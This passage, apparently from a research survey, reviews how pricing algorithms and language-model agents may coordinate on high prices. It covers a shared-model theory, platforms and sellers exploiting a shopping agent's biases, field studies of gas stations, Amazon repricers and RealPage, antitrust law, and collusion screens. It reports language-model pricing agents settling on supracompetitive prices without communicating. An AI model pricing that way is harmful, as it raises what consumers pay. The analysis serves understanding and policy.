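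The experiments with two products support this reading. Without a ban, same-model pairs averaged 2.98 on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scale, and pairs from different providers averaged 3.22. The Q-learner's effect also resembles GPT's in Lee's markets, since both kept changing their prices, which left their rivals nothing stable to settle on.

Copies of the same model can price differently depending on how firms connect them to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports experiments in which sellers offered identical products. Agents that received a summary of past results and returned a probability distribution over prices tended toward the competitive price when they played against copies of themselves. Under another setup, the agents could coordinate on high prices. An auditor who checked only a firm's model and instructions would miss this difference.

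### How a shared model could learn to favor high prices

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, offer a theory of what happens when competitors take advice from the same model. In each period, two sellers ask it whether to charge a high price or a low one, and both follow the answer. In their main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. The low price therefore earns a seller 0.5 more, whatever the rival does.

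The model is in a high-price mode with probability θ and otherwise in a low-price mode, and the mode is the same for both sellers. Each seller separately receives advice that matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. Settings that make a model's answers less random raise ρ, and businesses tend to choose them for important decisions.

Suppose θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. The two sellers get the same advice with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Their average profits are then

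- after high-price advice: 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62
- after low-price advice: 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 = 2.38

A provider that retrains the model on these results will conclude that high-price advice works better, and θ will rise. But the high price looks good only because the rival usually charges it at the same time. Hansen and colleagues' pricing software made the same mistake. At ρ = 0.70, the advice matches less often, the averages become 2.37 and 2.63, and retraining lowers θ.

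High prices can last only if ρ exceeds a threshold,

ρ > ½ [1 + √((2 − r)/r)]

where r, between 1 and 2, measures how profitable the high price is. In the example r is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.789. Above it, the outcome depends on where the model starts. At ρ = 0.85, a starting θ below 0.154 falls to zero, while a higher one moves toward 0.846. Each seller then receives high-price advice about 74 percent of the time, and the occasional low prices make the pattern harder to detect.

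Chance can still push the model to the competitive outcome if the provider retrains it on little data. In 20 simulated runs starting from θ = 0.5, 15 percent ended at the high level when the provider retrained the model after every period, and all did when it retrained the model every 64 periods.

The weakest assumption is that the sellers' requests share a mode. Two requests to a model use the same weights but not the same random draws. If each request had its own mode, the sellers' advice would be independent, low prices would earn more on average, and retraining would lower θ. So something the sellers have in common, such as the same market news in both prompts, has to put the model in the same mode for both. The provider also has to train on the sellers' results. Cao and Hu note that several providers collect users' conversations by default, but that doesn't show that any of them adjusts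 its model to raise merchants' profits.

There is better evidence that copies of a model share a leaning. All 220 of Lee's Claude firms opened at exactly 2.50, even though the sampling settings allowed randomness. The June 2026 revision of the theory, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, concludes that using different providers pushes a market toward competition. Lee's four-model market fits that prediction, but the Gemini and Claude pairing, which had the highest Δ of all, does not. Models from different providers may also lean the same way because they are trained on much the same text.

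Similar software can hurt customers without any retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes firms that predict what each customer will pay, and finds that customers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated. But similarity doesn't always help the agents. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that identical learners do worse in games where the best outcome requires them to act differently, such as when one of two rivals has to give way.

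### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same shopping agent

Coordination can also arise between agents that do different jobs and do not compete. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping platform, six sellers and an AI agent that buys on behalf of consumers. The platform decided how much its rankings should depend on sellers' payments, and which products to promote. The sellers chose how much to pay and how much persuasive language to put in their product descriptions. All of them used Q-learning to raise their own profit, and they never communicated.

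The shopping agent was a fixed formula with biases that researchers have measured in language models, especially a preference for products near the top of a list. In one test Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77 percent of the time. Because millions of shoppers may use the same agent, a trick that works on it once will work repeatedly.

Affonso measured consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Compared with a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulation, it changed as follows:

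| Who learned | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Adding the separate effects would give a loss of only 17.4 percent. The sellers' persuasion helped consumers when the platform ranked by quality, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When sellers could buy the top positions, persuasion helped worse products win. In another test with fixed rankings, the sellers' learning was harmful only when payments alone determined the order. It was still beneficial even when quality counted for one third of the ranking.

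Each side profits from the same weakness in the shopping agent, and removing the agent's biases made the effect disappear. Neither side needs to watch or punish the other, so this is not collusion in Harrington's sense. The size of the loss is uncertain because no language model did the shopping. But the simulation shows why an investigator who looks only for coordination among competing sellers could miss the platform's part in the harm.

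## Evidence from markets where pricing software is in use

Researchers studying a real market usually have to infer what software each seller runs and what price competition would produce. In a simulation, they know the software and can calculate the price. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe three difficulties. Firms rarely announce that they have started using pricing software. Those that use it may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their prices. And even if the software raises prices, it may do so by helping firms understand their customers better rather than through collusion.

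Field data also mix several sources of coordination. Software may learn to coordinate, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did. People may write pricing rules that avoid price wars. A single vendor may recommend prices to many competitors, using data it collects from all of them. The best field evidence so far that software learned to coordinate comes from one study of German gas stations, but the researchers could not rule out a shared vendor.

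### German gas stations

That study is Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Clark and Ershov summarize it in an article of the same title. Since August 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, and websites and apps show the prices to drivers. The researchers therefore had price records for stations across the country, and any pricing software could track rival stations' prices just as closely.

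Trade publications reported that AI pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017, but not which stations bought it. Assad and colleagues therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They used four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, and the sensitivity of prices to crude oil costs and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the evidence of a lasting change was strongest. If at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

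A station might adopt software because it has a good manager or because its neighborhood is changing, and either could affect its margin (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) even without the software. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that the brand's headquarters supported the software, a decision that should not depend on conditions at any one station.

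By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of the stations adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

Better demand prediction by the software, the main rival explanation, should also have raised margins at stations with no local competitor and at stations whose rivals had not adopted, but neither group's margins rose. The stations' reactions also fit tacit collusion. In markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In Assad and colleagues' January 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as one would expect if the software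 had to learn.

The weakest part of the study is its method of identifying adopters. The 2021 draft, which used three measures instead of four, classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9 percent, so both figures depend on the choice of measures. The estimated increase for two-station markets where both stations adopted changed less, at 38 percent, or about 3 cents a liter. A brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 for reasons other than adopting software could also look like an adopter. If two neighboring brands both decided to stop undercutting each other, margins would rise only where they competed, which is the pattern in the data.

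The researchers also could not see which company's software a station used. One product, from a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If neighboring stations shared a vendor, the coordination may have come from the vendor's design or from the data it pooled, rather than from separate programs learning about each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of gasoline-pricing software to find out. The study is therefore strong evidence that software weakened competition, but more limited evidence that it did so without anyone designing it to.

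### Retailers that react at different speeds

Fast pricing software can raise prices without using a learning algorithm. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine, including Claritin and Zyrtec, at five large online retailers. Their online appendix lists more than three million observations from four of the retailers. The researchers were not told what software the retailers used, but some retailers changed their prices far more often than others and responded automatically to rivals.

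In Brown and MacKay's theory, a firm that changes its prices slowly knows that a faster rival will respond to its new price before many customers have bought anything. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. This undercutting can raise prices despite looking like fierce competition, because the rival can no longer win customers by charging less.

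Hansen and colleagues' demand formula can illustrate the size of the effect. It gives a competitive price of 0.40 and a joint-monopoly price of 0.80. Suppose the slow firm sets its price first, knowing how the fast firm will respond.

| How the fast firm sets its price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the slow firm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
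| Most profitable reply to the slow firm's price | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.146 | 0.158 |
| Always 0.05 below the slow firm | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Always equal to the slow firm's price | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

*Own calculation from Hansen and colleagues' demand formula.*

If the fast firm picks its most profitable reply, prices rise a little, because the slow firm knows that its rival will respond to a higher price by charging more too. The undercutting rule raises prices much more because it keeps the gap between them fixed. The slow firm then has little reason to charge less, and it ends up at almost double the competitive price. The fast firm has to stick to the rule even though, with the slow firm at 0.75, it could earn more in the short run by dropping to about 0.52. Software helps by applying the rule automatically.

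A law review article, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), treats this as a separate kind of harm from collusion because it occurs in markets where firms compete. People choose the rule, and the price is high because the slow firm responds sensibly to it. The study therefore offers another explanation for high prices in markets with pricing software, but it is not evidence that algorithms learn to coordinate.

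How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. Brown and MacKay calculated the increase in markups from a model fitted to the data, rather than by comparing prices before and after a retailer bought faster software. Slow retailers may also charge more for other reasons, such as better service or more loyal customers. The simplest form of the theory doesn't fit the German results either. When a station with software competed with one without it, both stations' margins should have risen, but margins rose only when all the stations had adopted the software.

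A gasoline antitrust case provides better support. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies several gasoline retailers that shared detailed, frequently updated price data until a settlement cut one of them off. Competition weakened afterward. Byrne and colleagues argue that a firm can't react to prices it can't see, so its rivals can count on it to hold its own price. Keppo and colleagues found the opposite with language-model agents, whose prices were lower when only one of them could see the other's.

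### Repricing rules on Amazon

Most pricing software in online retail is much simpler than the programs in the simulations. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes typical "repricers" as sets of if-then rules that a seller fills in on a dashboard, and reports that these remain far more common than learning software.

Amazon puts all the offers for a product on one page, and most customers buy from whichever seller Amazon features in the "Buy Box", usually the cheapest. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2026) studied these sellers with data from a repricing company, including more than a billion price notifications from August 2018 to March 2020. The company's records show which rule each client used and when, so Musolff did not have to infer adoption.

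Sellers that started using repricing software lowered their own prices by 16.9 percent, and market prices fell by 9.7 percent. Most of them had chosen rules that undercut the cheapest rival. As more sellers chose these rules, repricing companies developed "resetting" rules to keep sellers from driving prices ever lower. A seller using a resetting rule undercuts rivals until the price reaches a minimum the seller has set, then raises it in the hope that they will follow.

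Independently deployed pricing software often does coordinate. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a seller's adoption of a resetting rule, which periodically raises its price, eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent. In one example, Amazon and an independent seller offered the same running shoe. Their prices fell in small steps for more than an hour and a half, until Amazon raised its price and the other seller soon followed. The whole cycle spanned only 10 cents, but the independent seller kept a margin of about 35 percent.

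The main alternative explanation is that sellers switch to a new rule just when they expect the market to change. Comparing prices before and after the switch can't fully rule this out. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle would reach the monopoly level if every seller used such rules, but cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer.

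Klein's Q-learning algorithms learned similar price cycles that nobody had programmed. On Amazon, by contrast, a company built the price jump into the pricing software it sold because it wanted competitors to follow. A researcher with only price data could not tell whether the software had learned to coordinate or was following a rule its seller had written.

Repricing companies have a reason to offer less aggressive pricing rules, because profitable clients keep their subscriptions. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how much the dashboard's design matters in a laboratory experiment. Participants were paired, and each built a rule that competed against the other's for 50 periods, with prices from 2 to 10 and no costs. The rule set a starting price and how to respond when the seller held the Buy Box and when it did not. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could choose from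 ready-made rules, and some could ask a language model for advice.

Most of these changes raised prices, mainly because people chose higher starting prices and more lenient rules. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat rule, which responds to a rival in kind. Access to a language model's advice did not raise them further. So a vendor can reduce competition between its clients through the suggestions and default settings it gives them, even if it doesn't set any of their prices.

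Language models also built pricing rules in this experiment. Models that reason before answering often chose tit-for-tat, and their prices were substantially higher than those in the human markets. Models without that ability more often chose undercutting rules and set low prices. These are laboratory results. Firms have only begun to use language models for pricing, and there does not yet seem to be a field study of how this affects market prices.

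Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied sellers' prices and advertising using data from nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon. They inferred which sellers used algorithms from whether their prices moved together. Algorithm use was associated with higher prices for products that shoppers compare carefully, but with lower prices where comparison takes more effort. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, Berman gives electronics as an example of the first group and toothpaste, for which advertising matters more, as an example of the second. Prices in the second group may be lower because the algorithms avoid bidding against each other for advertising, which reduces sellers' costs, and sellers pass on some of the savings.

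That would make coordination good for some shoppers. But correlated prices are a weak sign of algorithm use, since two sellers' prices also move together when a shared supplier raises its prices. The study can't show whether any algorithms involved had learned their behavior or were following rules.

### Software that helps one firm

A firm can gain from pricing software even if its competitors don't react. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured adoption across US industries using online job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it posted an advertisement that required AI skills and contained the word "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has risen more than tenfold since 2010. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt, and adopters' sales, employment, assets and markups grew faster.

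Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared the measure with disclosures from the few firms, such as Uber, that reveal their plans for AI pricing. They also report that the consulting firm Deloitte posted the most AI-pricing jobs and JPMorgan Chase the seventh most. The measure is broad, and some of those employees presumably build software for clients or price financial assets and have no role in setting consumer prices.

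Growth in markups among adopters doesn't show that the software raised them, because a growing firm can also afford to hire AI specialists. Adams and colleagues explain their results with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers' demand. The model has no competitors, so it can't show coordination. For this question, the study is mainly a warning that markups can rise at firms using pricing software for reasons unrelated to rivals.

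Tests inside a single company support the same conclusion. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 experiments in twelve European countries, in which an online retailer compared an algorithm with manual pricing. The results were good enough that the algorithm now makes most of the retailer's algorithmic pricing decisions for sales campaigns. Experiments like these are better than most field studies at showing what software does for the firm that uses it, but they can't show whether competitors would eventually adapt and prices across the market would rise.

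### One vendor for many landlords

In US rental housing, many competing landlords get rent recommendations from the same company, RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied two of its programs, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage already owned YieldStar when it bought LRO in 2017. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of RealPage's recommendations. The company settled a federal antitrust suit over its software in November 2025.

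Calder-Wang and Kim had annual rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. The data covered 37,216 buildings in 2019, and about a quarter of them used the software by the end of that year. They collected adoption dates by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media. Unlike the German researchers, they could see which product each landlord had.

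The main alternative explanation to coordination is responsive pricing, in which software adjusts rents to market conditions faster than people do. The study found clear evidence of it. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. Coordination would also raise rents in a recovery, so a simple comparison of buildings in that period can't distinguish the two explanations.

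Differences between neighborhoods are more informative. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software only made rents more responsive, rents and occupancy among its users should have moved in the same direction as more landlords adopted it. The number of buildings using the other program had no significant effect. However, rising costs in the same neighborhoods could also produce this pattern.

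To address that problem, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand and worked backward from the rents. Any assumption about how landlords set rents implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives an implied cost. If the assumption is right, unexplained changes in the implied cost should be unrelated to factors that affect competition but not costs. Before RealPage bought LRO, the assumption that users of the same program maximize their combined profit fit better than the assumption that each user maximizes its own. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs, and the test for full coordination after the purchase was not significant either. They think the two products had not yet been integrated.

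The paper estimates that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments that use the software, that comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

A White House estimate is much higher. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) tried to separate the cost of coordination from any benefits of the software. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, reports the result as $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. This is not independent confirmation because, according to its technical appendix, the Council took its measures of renters' sensitivity to price from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper and assumed that landlords' pricing power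 grows steadily with the share of apartments using the software.

Those measures also show why the software's design matters. If one building's rent rises by 1 percent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 percent. If all landlords raise rents by 1 percent, demand falls by only 1.93 percent, because renters have nowhere cheaper to go. Under the standard pricing formula, the most profitable markup is 21 percent of the rent (1/4.79) for a landlord acting alone and 52 percent (1/1.93) for all landlords acting together. Landlords that share a program own only some of the buildings, so their most profitable joint markup lies in between. RealPage says its software uses pooled, anonymized rent data to help estimate how sensitive renters are to price. Calder-Wang and Kim could not find out whether it calculates how renters respond when one landlord raises rents or when all its clients do.

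The answer determines whether anyone designed the coordination. A programmer might have chosen the group's sensitivity on purpose, but software that raised many clients' rents at the same time could also arrive at it by mistake, as Hansen and colleagues' sellers did without sharing any data. The rent data can't distinguish these possibilities, and Calder-Wang and Kim say they can't explain how the coordination arises.

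Pooled data can also affect rents without coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that competing landlords with better information may set different rents even if each pursues only its own profit, and develops a model to separate this effect from collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) argues that sharing occupancy data intensifies competition, because landlords then compete under current conditions instead of average ones. In their model, landlords also gain less from colluding when buildings are nearly full, since a full building can't take a rival's tenants. An article from PYMNTS suggests that this explains why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small.

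### Gasoline retailers that coordinated without software

People can also learn to coordinate through prices alone. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, followed every gas station in one city for 15 years. Over about three of those years, the largest firms led price increases and experimented until their competitors recognized a new pricing pattern they could follow. Rahman (2016), discussing an earlier version of the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, identifies the city as Perth, Australia, and reports that margins grew by up to 75 percent.

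A follow-up, *Negotiating Coordination* (2026), uses hourly prices to study gasoline firms that moved from one shared pricing pattern to another over five years. According to a notice for a March 2026 seminar by Byrne, the firms fought price wars and experimented for three years, learning one another's strategies, before they settled on the new pattern. The price wars punished firms that departed from the old pattern but also helped the firms find a new one. Margins eventually rose by 30 percent, and the change led to a federal antitrust case.

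These increases are similar in size to the one in Germany, so high margins and quick retaliation are not by themselves evidence that software is responsible. The human retailers took years to coordinate, while the German stations took about one year after both had adopted software. Software may learn faster, but the markets differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish that. The human cases also make another explanation of the German results more plausible, in which managers who receive faster information about competitors learn to avoid price wars themselves and set up their software accordingly.

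## How competition authorities look for collusion

Researchers found high margins and quick retaliation among gasoline retailers in Germany and Australia, but neither is illegal in itself. To win a price-fixing case, a competition authority or a private plaintiff normally has to prove that the firms agreed with each other. Authorities use statistics mainly to decide where to look for such an agreement.

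### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of agreement. Competitors who agree on prices therefore break the law even if no one shows that customers were harmed, while a firm that only watches its rivals and charges a similar price does nothing illegal, however high the price.

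Conspirators seldom leave a written agreement behind, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone are not enough, and plaintiffs also need additional evidence, known as "plus factors". *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit federal appeals court on hotel prices in Atlantic City, gives a non-exhaustive list of three: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances that firms gave one another.

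The first two often add little when a market has only a few sellers. Every seller has a motive to keep prices high, and a firm that expects its rivals to match a price cut has a good reason not to make one. When Calvano and colleagues' algorithms were playing best replies to each other, an economist could take that as evidence of tacit collusion, but a defense lawyer could use it to argue that each firm was acting in its own interest.

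Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, but stop short of an agreement. A concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. Firms are allowed to adapt to what they see their competitors doing, and parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

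### Shared software and pooled data

The recent US cases concern competitors that bought pricing software from the same company. Plaintiffs usually describe this as a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, with the software company as the hub and its clients as the spokes. The arrangement counts as price fixing only if the clients also have an agreement with each other, which lawyers call the rim.

Two appeals courts have considered software from one such company, Cendyn, and reached different results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, hotel guests argued that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had all licensed Cendyn's software and that room prices then rose. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. They also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another.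 The court ruled against them because competitors may independently buy the same advice, even if each knows the others are buying it.

The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what their guests want. Each hotel learns something useful but has as much reason to compete as before. The comparison fits software that only measures demand, but it fits less well if the software learns from prices that have been moving together, as Hansen and colleagues' programs did, and so never finds that undercutting would be profitable. The judges added in a footnote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

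The guests in the Atlantic City case did allege this. According to their complaint, each casino hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, and the software used everyone's data to recommend a rate to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy fell 8 percent while their room revenue rose about 22 percent. Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill rooms because guests also gamble. The judges therefore thought that keeping rates up as occupancy fell supported an inference of collusion, and in July 2026 they allowed the case to proceed.

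So far, nobody has proved these allegations. At such an early stage, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and the judges said they were drawing no conclusions about how the software works. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that courts will dismiss claims of an agreement unless the plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' sensitive, nonpublic data to recommend prices.

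The federal settlement with RealPage, a company that recommends rents to many competing landlords, also focuses on data. Under the terms described in the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data when its software calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its current models may not estimate separate effects for any area smaller than a state.

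The department also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. Any limits on rent changes must now be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own. A monitor will check compliance for three years. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Competing landlords can still get their recommendations from the same models.

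The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) goes a little further. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data, confidential or not, to influence a price. Since January 2026, it has been illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the prices it recommends. Plaintiffs can also start a case more easily, because their complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, but they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, sums up the law as the same prohibited conduct with a lower standard for complaints.

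### When each firm's software learns by itself

The Atlantic City judges quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to explain why software can be a tool for conspiracy. She argued that if it isn't acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, it probably isn't acceptable for an algorithm either. Most of the simulations and language-model experiments, however, have no such intermediary. Each firm runs its own program, which reads only prices that its rivals have already charged, and nobody tells it to coordinate, so a plaintiff would have almost no evidence beyond parallel prices.

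California's law doesn't close this gap. Two sellers that use the same commercial language model and show it each other's prices might meet the definition of a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, the software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) expect that landlords may one day need only an AI agent and a prompt about efficiency to do what the government accused RealPage's clients of doing. Their evidence is a ten-round simulation, but Fish and colleagues also found high prices without any shared data in much larger experiments.

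European law has a provision that could apply even if the firms never had any contact. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), the Commission confirms that tacit coordination can make firms collectively dominant without an agreement. It looks at four factors:

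- whether the firms can easily arrive at a common understanding of how to coordinate
- whether each can see if the others are keeping to it
- whether a credible deterrent keeps them from departing from it
- whether competitors or customers outside the group could undo it

These are close to the conditions for tacit collusion in the repeated pricing game. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone threatened or punished a rival. The prospect of a return to normal competition, which is the punishment in the grim trigger, can be enough of a deterrent. The European Commission expects that algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind, because they can make rivals' conduct easier to observe and coordination possible in more complicated markets.

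However, a dominant position is not illegal until the firms abuse it, and the guidelines deal only with abuses that exclude competitors. Two sellers whose algorithms have learned to charge 1.80 instead of 1.47 have not excluded anyone. An authority would have to argue that the price itself is excessive, which is a different kind of abuse. The Commission acknowledges that Article 102 has rarely been enforced against tacit coordination. For now, high prices that separate algorithms have learned on their own are probably lawful in the United States and hard to challenge in Europe.

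### Screening for suspicious markets

Authorities have traditionally relied on cartel members to turn themselves in. Under a leniency program, the first firm to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). But leniency works only if somebody knows about the collusion. When algorithms have learned to coordinate, managers may have nothing to confess, and investigators have to start from market data.

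Competition authorities usually look for collusion with screens, which *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* (Abrantes-Metz and Bajari) defines as statistical tests designed to detect conspiracies to manipulate a market. Structural screens test whether a market is prone to collusion, while behavioral screens test whether the firms' conduct looks coordinated.

A structural screen checks whether a market has conditions that favor collusion. Idowu and colleagues list several, including a small number of firms that deal with each other repeatedly and can observe one another, large gains from coordinating, and high barriers to new competitors. An authority can check for these before anyone has done anything wrong, which helps it decide which markets to watch. But many markets that meet these conditions are competitive, so a structural screen produces a lot of false alarms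 on its own.

Checklists may also miss markets where software has made coordination easier. Differences in firms' costs, which checklists often treat as a protection against collusion, weakened coordination only modestly in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

### Prices that hardly move

The obvious behavioral screen is to look for high prices, but authorities rarely have the data on firms' costs that they would need to estimate the competitive price. The FTC has monitored gasoline prices for unusual increases, but those it had found by 2005 were either brief or had an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline. Looking for identical prices has not worked well either. A unit that the US Department of Justice set up in the 1970s to investigate identical bids for government contracts uncovered no conspiracies in six years.

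Both examples come from *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2005), in which Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues proposed looking at how much prices vary instead. They began with a proven case in which suppliers rigged their bids to sell frozen fish to a US military purchasing center in Philadelphia. For one product, frozen perch, the researchers had weekly prices from 1987 to 1989, and they could use the price of fresh perch as a good measure of cost. The conspiracy collapsed after reports of an investigation, so the researchers could compare prices before and after the collapse.

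| Dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After its collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 3.54 | 2.97 |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| Average cost | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.114 | 0.173 |

*Results from Abrantes-Metz and colleagues. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.*

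After the collapse, the average price fell by only 16 percent, while the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Costs also varied more, but not nearly enough to explain the increase in price variation.

A cartel is likely to keep its prices steady for two main reasons. Each price change requires the members to coordinate again, which takes effort and is risky. The cartel may also not pass on its cost changes in full, either to avoid making customers suspicious or because members might use a cost change as an excuse to cheat. Competing firms have to keep their prices much more closely in line with their costs.

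In an invented example of how the screen works, a product's unit cost changes over five weeks. Competing sellers charge the cost plus 0.50. A cartel aims for a price of 3.10 and passes on only a fifth of each cost change.

| Week | Unit cost | Competitive price | Cartel price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 2.80 | 3.14 |
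| 5 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Average | 2.10 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.032 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

*Own calculation.*

The cartel's weekly prices differ from their average by −0.02, 0.02, −0.04, 0.04 and 0. The squares of these differences sum to 0.004. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of weeks, gives 0.001, whose square root is about 0.032. Dividing that by the average price of 3.10 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.010, about a sixth of the competitive figure. An investigator who sees only the prices would compare 0.010 with the coefficient for similar markets, or for the same market in earlier years.

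The screen can also wrongly flag sellers who are competing. In the same example, if competing sellers had a supply contract that fixed their cost at 2.10, they would charge 2.60 every week, and their coefficient of variation would be zero, lower than the cartel's.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to 279 gas stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They looked for groups of neighboring stations with high but unusually steady prices, and found none. The highest coefficient of variation at any station was only about one and a half times the lowest, compared with a more than fourfold difference in the perch case. They point out that the stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed collusion. The study therefore gives no error rate. It shows that the screen would have picked out one known cartel, which the researchers had used to design it.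 They were left unsure whether screening for conspiracies was a good use of an authority's limited resources.

Some algorithmic coordination would also pass this test, such as the price cycles of Klein's Q-learning algorithms, because the prices keep moving.

### Sudden changes

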